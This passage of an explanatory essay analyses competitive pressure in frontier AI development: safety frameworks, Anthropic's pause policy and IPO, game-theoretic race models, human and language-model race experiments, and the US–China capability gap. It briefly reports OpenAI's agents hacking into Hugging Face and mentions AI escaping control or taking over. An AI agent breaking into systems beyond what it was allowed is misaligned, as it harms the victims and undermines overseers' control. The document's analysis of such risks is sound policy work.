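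Other developers have similar exceptions. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer, saying that whether the company adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

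OpenAI's exception applies only if a competitor has released something dangerous, while Anthropic's promises can lapse when a competitor merely gets close. OpenAI also starts with strict requirements that it may lower, whereas Anthropic now starts with more modest ones that it may raise. Under all three frameworks, one careless developer could weaken the promises of the others. Such promises are most useful if companies can see each other's safeguards, which they mostly can't at present.

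### Do competitors copy safety measures?

Amodei calls his strategy a race to the top, in which competitors copy one another's safety practices to win staff, customers and trust. For example, he says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

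Some evidence supports this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies later added similar filters for biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

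The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic caused all of this. Companies had other reasons to publish a safety plan in the autumn of 2023, because governments were meeting at Bletchley and the G7 was writing a code of conduct. Still, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), which argues that the strategy is deeply flawed, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

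It is less clear that competitors copy safety measures that delay their releases. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes Amodei as saying that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some commercial advantage for safety, but it would be evidence of a race to the top only if other companies started accepting similar delays.

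Companies can also copy weaker promises. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as an excuse to loosen their own, without adding the new reports. If Anthropic's example is as influential as Amodei says, its influence is a drawback of the 2026 change as well as a benefit of the 2023 policy.

### Does a careful leader speed everyone up?

The main objection to the race to the top is that a company can't lead the field without also pushing it forward. Each strong model shows competitors what is possible, attracts more investment and gives them a reason to hurry. Amodei accepts this in his November essay, writing that there is a "real tension" because the strategy works better for the leading company, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to manage the tension, has made mistakes, and has often given up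 revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks its record justifies the strategy overall.

A careful company that brings superintelligence forward has to reduce the risk enough to make up for the lost time. As a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe today, and each year of delay lowers that risk by a tenth, as in one of Bostrom's examples. Two years of delay would cut the risk by 19%, to about 16% (20% × 0.9²). A company that brings superintelligence forward by two years therefore has to cut the risk by at least 19% through its influence on safety. If it brings superintelligence forward by only one year, 10% is enough. Nobody knows how much Anthropic has lowered the risk or sped up superintelligence, and a list of its sacrifices doesn't measure the speed-up. The calculation also leaves out the people whom earlier AI might save.

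In October 2026, Amodei and Calvin exchanged lists of nine items each. Amodei's included the Mythos delay, strict biological safeguards, support for California's AI safety law and refusing to sell to companies controlled from China. Calvin's included a team designing Anthropic's own chips, $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei described these four as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. That seems fair, but a leading company would speed up the field through its ordinary business. METR's finding that Anthropic's development had sped up is consistent with this.

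Another defence of leading is that a company can use its lead for safety later, by pausing just before AI becomes too dangerous. CA23 thinks this is what Anthropic really plans to do, and estimates that the company will be less than a month ahead by then. A month would allow some extra testing, but the pauses Bostrom found best usually lasted months or years. Competitors also gain ground whenever a company waits, so Anthropic can't use the same months of lead to delay both one model and the next.

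In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, a longtime critic of AI companies who posts as So8res, isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Williams and Freund make a similar but more practical argument. If the problem is that one company can't slow down alone, then by its own logic Anthropic should push hard for rules that bind all of them. In early 2026, they thought its efforts fell short.

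### The money

Staying at the frontier is also very expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, however, and after a profit in the second quarter the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

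Anthropic has made $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total. At the third quarter's rate of about $68 billion a year, the $895.4 billion equals roughly 13 years of revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would be nearly five times higher after a year, and the commitments would be much more manageable. The contracts only make sense if Anthropic expects much more growth.

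The pressure on Anthropic comes from future bills and the fear of losing customers to better models, not from a current shortage of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company told investors that it needed to keep releasing models to stay competitive, and that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Mowshowitz goes further, reading the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If that reading is right, Anthropic thinks it needs recursive self-improvement to survive as a business, even though this is one of its greatest fears.

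A slowdown that applied to every company would remove the fear of losing customers to a better model, but Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing power. It could use much of that power to run existing models for customers, since many businesses have barely begun to use them. That might not bring in enough money, so a company in this position has a strong reason to prefer a slowdown that leaves plenty of room for growth.

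Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reports that the offering raised about $81 billion and that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Shareholders have little power to tell it what to do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out three main protections:

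- As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.
- A company that belongs to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

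This should stop investors from replacing the board because it delayed a model, but Anthropic still faces other financial pressures. Suppliers can demand payment without any votes, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff whose pay includes shares. Mowshowitz also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' control gives them more freedom to act on their beliefs, but they believe Anthropic should stay at the frontier.

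### Dissent inside and around the companies

A careful company can be safer than its rivals only if its staff can tell it when it isn't being careful. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

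Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because other employees may not know what is allowed.

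Anthropic has had its own disagreements. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in 2026, and Amodei said in a television interview that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. According to Soares, Coxon rejected that description almost immediately. Some of those who stay are also very worried. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, has put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

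The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company for dropping its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, by the Center's count. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so their objections probably differ.

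Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as losing allies who helped create it. That could weaken Amodei's "race to the top" strategy, which relies on people who care about safety choosing Anthropic and telling its competitors why. If those people start turning Anthropic down, the same mechanism should pressure Anthropic to change, provided there is a more careful company for them to join.

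## When does a race make every developer less careful?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause mainly because it expected less careful rivals to keep going. Competition can push every developer into taking more risk, but it doesn't have to. A lot depends on what each developer would do if it were sure the others would slow down. If it would speed up to take advantage, only enforcement can slow the race. If it would rather slow down too, giving developers a way to check on one another may be enough.

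### Two kinds of race

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each go fast, by building a superintelligence as soon as possible, or go slow, by holding off. If only one goes fast, it finishes first. If both do, each is equally likely to finish first. If the first superintelligence obeys its developer, that developer gains 10 points and the other loses 10. If people lose control of it, both developers lose 90 points, whoever built it. If both go slow, both get 0.

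With a 5% risk of losing control, a developer that goes fast alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 points. The table lists A's expected points first, then B's.

| 5% risk | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A goes fast | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by going fast whether B goes slow (5 instead of 0) or fast (−4.5 instead of −14), and B is in the same position. Both therefore go fast and lose 4.5 points each, although each would have scored 0 if both had gone slow. A promise to go slow does little here unless someone penalizes breaking it, because each developer gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it.

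The numbers change if the risk is 20%.

| 20% risk | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A goes fast | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A now loses 10 points by going fast alone, so it prefers to go slow if B does. But if B goes fast, A still does better by going fast too, so once both are going fast, neither gains by slowing down alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. If both are going slow, trust and a way to check each other's pace can be enough to keep them slow, because neither gains by cheating.

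These payoffs follow a model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher. In that model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk of losing control exceeds

W / (W + D),

where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss if control fails. In the example this is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. The formula doesn't include the cost of losing to a rival. People often give that cost as the reason why no agreement could last, but in this model it can't turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. It only increases how much the developers need to trust each other.

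Developers may need to trust each other a lot before slowing down. At a 20% risk, A should go slow if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that B will too. At an 11% risk, just above the dividing line, A would have to be 90% sure that B will. Verification therefore has to be much better when developers think the danger is barely large enough to justify slowing down.

Disagreement about the risk can also ruin an agreement. If developer A puts the risk at 20% and developer B puts it at 5%, B will go fast whatever A does. A knows this, so it goes fast too. Since the heads of AI companies give very different estimates, one confident developer could keep the others racing even if all of them would prefer that nobody raced.

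A reader of the essay raised the further problem that an executive might expect a superintelligence to cure ageing. If the executive values living for centuries as much as they fear the catastrophe, W equals D and the dividing line rises to 50%.

### Is racing in a racer's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that even the likely winner would do better not to race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They write mainly about governments, but much of the reasoning also applies to companies. For the sake of argument, they accept that AGI could arrive soon and might let whoever controls it dominate everyone else.

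Their main objection is that racing increases several dangers at once. A rushed AI might take over. If it obeys its owners, they might use it to seize power, or a rival that expects to lose the race might start a war to stop them. People could also hand over more decisions to AI until they no longer control their own institutions. These dangers depend on different assumptions, so someone who thinks an AI takeover is impossible still has reason to worry about the rest.

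Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the usual view of the race with a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If the extra danger lowered the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, this would become an assurance game, in which each side does best by doing what the other does. For going slow to be best whatever the other side did, the payoff when both race would also have to fall below 0. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because each side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race.

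*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which companies deploy AI as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by it. In its model, even a risk of extinction doesn't deter them, because each prefers a small chance of surviving as the leader to certain destruction as the follower. It also finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the last stage, when one side might break away, less stable.

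The two papers differ mostly on what the alternative to racing is. A developer that can bring about a world in which nobody builds AGI should compare racing with that outcome, while one that is sure somebody will build AGI should compare winning with losing. An assurance game contains both situations, and the same developer could reasonably go slow in the first and fast in the second.

The argument against racing is weaker for a company's everyday decisions. A developer can earn billions from a slightly better model without dominating anyone, and other people would bear most of the harm if that model caused an accident. So two companies could both prefer to stop short of superintelligence and still face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to skip a month of testing on their next release.

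### Cutting corners to stay ahead

Developers can also choose how careful to be, instead of just going fast or slow. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this choice. Each team has a level of skill, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is

skill − safety,

and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is then 1 minus the winner's safety. For example, a team with a skill of 1.2 and a safety of 0.5 scores 0.7. It would lose to a less skilled team that scores 0.8, with a skill of 1.0 and a safety of only 0.2. The winner would then have an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

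Two other numbers affect how careful the teams are. The first, µ, measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. When it is high, a team gains less by being reckless. The second, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, then each of n teams chooses

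safety = µ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. With µ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety of only 0.4. The table uses the model's formulas to give the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
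| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but they are useful for seeing how the risk changes. More teams and more enmity usually make a disaster more likely. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can lower the risk. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

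Knowing more about rivals also raises the risk in most of these cases. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team is only as safe as it can be without losing its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity were half as strong, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6.

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu finds that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that even a small advantage nearly settles who wins. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety sharply. Publishing more about the pace of AI development could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how close the leaders turn out to be. Developers in an assurance game, however,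 need information about each other's safeguards before they can trust one another.

A leader could also offer the team behind it something in return for not racing. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something if it ends. When the prize for winning is large, however, its success depends on how far ahead the leader is.

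### Why more firms can make the race worse

A newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), explains why companies might race towards something they expect to harm them. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

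The paper also finds a critical number of firms. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it if fewer firms than this are competing, and a negative expected value if more are. Firms still race when the expected value is negative.

A much simpler game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first AGI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe even if its developer is as careful as possible. A firm can go faster by accepting some extra risk, r, and its chance of finishing first is its own r divided by the total for all firms. Success is worth 10 points to the winner and nothing to the others. A catastrophe costs every firm 90 points, whoever causes it. If each of n firms makes its best choice given what the others do, then

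r = 0.95k / (10 + k), where k = (n − 1) / n.

With two firms, k is 0.5 and r is about 4.5%, so the total risk is 9.5%. Being first is worth 10 × (1 − risk) − 90 × risk, which becomes negative when the risk exceeds 10%.

| Firms | Risk of catastrophe | Value to a firm of being first | Value to it if a rival is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0 | no rival |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.5 | −8.6 |
| 3 | 10.9% | −0.9 | −9.8 |
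| 5 | 12.0% | −2.0 | −10.8 |

The critical size here is between two and three firms. With three firms, each would be better off if nobody reached AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would much rather win than lose. Dropping out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by a rival. This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and still spend billions building it.

According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three economists work, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. Anthropic's current promises give a careless rival little reason to slow down, because they can lapse when that rival gets close. The economists also point out that companies may want industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common rules reduce the pressure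 on each of them to sacrifice safety.

Limits on computing power could backfire in this model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but with few enough firms it also makes AGI safer, because they can do more safety work. When the number of firms is above the critical size, more resources make AGI more dangerous. A government that restricted chips would need to know whether the industry was above or below that size, and nobody has estimated that reliably. Merging firms or starting a cautious public project could reduce the risk in some cases, but a merger would also give fewer people control over very powerful AI.

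### When being second costs little

Competition does not necessarily make companies careless if a company that releases its product late can still win customers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release a product now or test it first and release it later. Depending on the conditions, the model produces a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or no race.

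Suppose each firm's product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and testing would reliably identify an unsafe one. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 point per period from a safe product, but pays 4.5 points in compensation if it releases an unsafe one. Releasing without tests is then worth, on average, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1 points in the first period.

A firm might still do it to win customers before its rival arrives. If the two products are similar enough that there is a 72% chance both are safe, and later profits count as much as earlier ones, the gain from being first is

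0.72 × (share of the market the first firm keeps − 0.5).

A firm that releases early and alone has to weigh this gain against the full expected loss of 0.1. If both firms release early, they split the market and the compensation, so each has to weigh the gain against an expected loss of only 0.05.

| Share the first firm keeps | Gain from being first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.036 | Both test first |
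| 60% | 0.072 | Each releases early only if it expects the other to |
| 70% | 0.144 | Both release early |

The products are equally dangerous in all three rows, and only the reward for being first changes. In practice, that reward depends on how hard it is for customers to switch and on whether a leader can use its customers' data to improve its model. The title of best model has been changing hands quickly, which suggests that technical leads are short. But being first would be worth much more if a company could use its best model to pull further ahead.

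Competition can even make firms wait too long. If internal tests are poor and the two products are very similar, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and see what goes wrong. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, with no further damage. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

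### What people did in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and its main analysis covers 338. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, giving an expected length of nine rounds.

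Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 points, with more for Unsafe whatever the rival chose. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their points from the race. The chance of this was

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe.

A winner's maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance.

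The table shows how many points a player in that group could expect from making the same choice in every round of an average race.

| 60% maximum risk | Rival always chooses Safe | Rival always chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player always chooses Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Player always chooses Unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

This is an assurance game, although the full game is more complicated because players could also switch between the two choices. Two players who trusted each other could both have played Safe and done well, but players in this group chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

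People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful, but the two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. In the 10% group, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other two. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

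The rival's last move was a much better predictor of a player's choice. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. Players often copy each other in repeated games, and this copying is what one would expect if they were willing to be careful only while their rival was.

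The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This increase was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again with new players.

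Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that players who were behind chose Unsafe because it gave them a chance to catch up. Against a rival who plays Safe, Unsafe gains half a step per round, so a player who is one step behind can draw level in two rounds. Players who expected to lose could also take the higher payment for Unsafe at no risk, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. This wouldn't hold for AI companies, because a company that caused a catastrophe wouldn't escape it by losing the race.

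### What language models did in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average of 56%, but individual humans varied much more than the runs of any one model.

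It is unclear whether the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the same game was presented with a different story. It never chose Unsafe with one story, but chose it in up to about a third of its moves with others.

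Pham and colleagues also tried races with three to five players and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). But when the researchers told it that it was playing for an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). These results make language models poor substitutes for human players. They are even less suited to predicting how a company would behave, because a company's decision involves many people and far more than a few instructions in a prompt.

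### From games to companies

The formal models assume that going faster means being less safe, and then calculate when a firm would accept that trade-off. They therefore can't show that competition makes real developers less careful. They are useful for identifying what to look for, such as how many serious rivals there are, how large the leader's advantage is, and whether developers believe each other's promises.

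The experiment has different limitations. Its players were anonymous and had a few pounds at stake, whereas companies have reputations, regulators and employees who can leave. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, while in AI development other people could suffer most of the harm, which might make a company more reckless than the players. Public pressure and the threat of lawsuits might make it more careful. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, because every pair played under the same competitive rules. A better test would compare people who race against a rival with people who develop the same technology alone.

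Before ChatGPT, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety. They added that companies might have to work together to solve collective-action problems. Their paper gives a good reason to expect the problem, but it doesn't measure how much testing companies skip.

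Researchers could measure whether a race makes developers less careful by comparing how long they test a model when a rival is about to release one and when no rival is close. They would also need to know what the testers did, since better tools can make a shorter test just as good. Developers don't publish this information consistently enough for a convincing comparison.

Evidence from individual companies is mixed on whether competition makes them less careful. Anthropic's development moved faster than its longer studies of biological risk, but the company might have moved just as fast without competitors. Anthropic also gave up some of its lead by delaying Mythos over the risk of cyberattacks, which suggests that competition doesn't always override caution.

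Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development after its agents hacked into the AI model host Hugging Face over the summer. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, within weeks of the incident, so the pause was either short or didn't cover that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

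Both companies were therefore willing to delay some work while their rivals kept going. But Anthropic was responding to a danger it had found in its own model, and OpenAI was responding to a break-in. It is harder to find out whether competition makes companies skip tests for dangers that nobody has noticed yet, because a skipped test produces no results.

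## Does competition with China rule out a slowdown?

A US law could make every American developer slow down, which would ease much of the pressure they put on one another, but it couldn't bind Moonshot, Alibaba or any other Chinese company. Opponents of such laws argue that China would jump ahead, and Amodei once told ChinaTalk that this argument was "absolutely correct". How much of a slowdown the argument rules out depends on the size of the American lead. Estimates range from about three to ten months, which leaves room for a short slowdown without China, but probably not for the year or two that Amodei now hopes to gain.

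### The case against slowing down alone

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, write that its supporters have to assume that developers could build AGI soon and that whoever controls it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of everyone else. A country's security would then depend on who got that advantage. Supporters also have to assume that some rival is already racing for it or soon will be. If all of this is true, a country that slows down alone risks its independence and gains very little, because the rival builds the dangerous technology anyway.

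In a passage from *We Must Pace the Frontier* quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that Chinese projects would take the risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, he argues, China could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones run by AI. On this view, an American slowdown could leave the danger of an AI takeover as high as before and add the danger of Chinese domination.

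Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei skips several steps between a better model and military dominance. Drones need minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units that know how to use them. A lead would matter a great deal if, for example, China could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect or repair, but a lead of a few places on a leaderboard might not matter at all, especially if the order changes with the next release.

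A large American lead has dangers too. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified. So a longer lead protects the United States against Chinese dominance but may make war more likely.

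### Slowing by as much as the lead

Amodei's answer is that democracies can slow down, but only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and both sides are improving at the same speed. If the Americans stop completely, the Chinese draw level after six months. If the Americans go at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so it lasts a year. In general,

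time until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (1 − American speed),

where American speed is a fraction of Chinese speed.

| American lead | Americans stop | Half speed | Three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10 months | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |

Spreading a slowdown over a longer period doesn't lengthen the total delay. A six-month lead lets American developers delay reaching a given level of capability by six months, whether they stop for six months or work at three-quarters speed for two years.

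Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. None of the leads in the table is that long. By his own rule, the United States therefore needs either an agreement with China or some way to slow China down, and he asks for both. The last of his plan's three steps is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres in other countries.

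A cautious government wouldn't plan to use the whole lead, because it doesn't know exactly how long the lead is. It would also have to decide when to slow down. If AI starts to speed up its own development, being a month behind could mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now. But Bostrom argues that this is also when safety researchers could make the best use of an extra month.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

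The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026) described it as probably the most capable Chinese model at the time. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, on one index, it matched a closed American model within 93 days. On another index, it was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

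In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and claimed that it rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A company's own claim is weaker evidence than an outside test, and Alibaba didn't publish the model's weights for others to examine.

Other estimates are harder to compare because they use different units. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind US models in performance in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla in months. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, three months behind on average, or about seven points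 on its capabilities index. Epoch AI's estimate covers open-weight models from every country and excludes closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max.

How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the leading developers are advancing. Seven points on Epoch's index took about 15 months at the average pace between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but little more than four months at the pace between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. A Chinese developer could therefore end up far fewer months behind without getting any closer in ability.

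The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or accidentally train it on them, which makes it look better than it is. The longer estimate is probably more useful for predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

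All of these comparisons use released models. Anthropic had Mythos for about four months before releasing it generally, so anyone comparing only public models that spring would have underestimated the American lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know even less about those.

### Chips, copying and open weights

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. In a policy paper described in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers are much closer to their American competitors than the gap in computing power alone would suggest.

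Anthropic thinks Chinese companies keep up partly by using smuggled American chips and data centres abroad. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This can improve a model quickly without the company having to work out every method itself. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese companies also keep up because they have learned to do more with less computing power. If that is the main reason, better enforcement of the export controls would help much less. Anthropic benefits commercially from limits on its Chinese competitors, though this doesn't make its evidence wrong.

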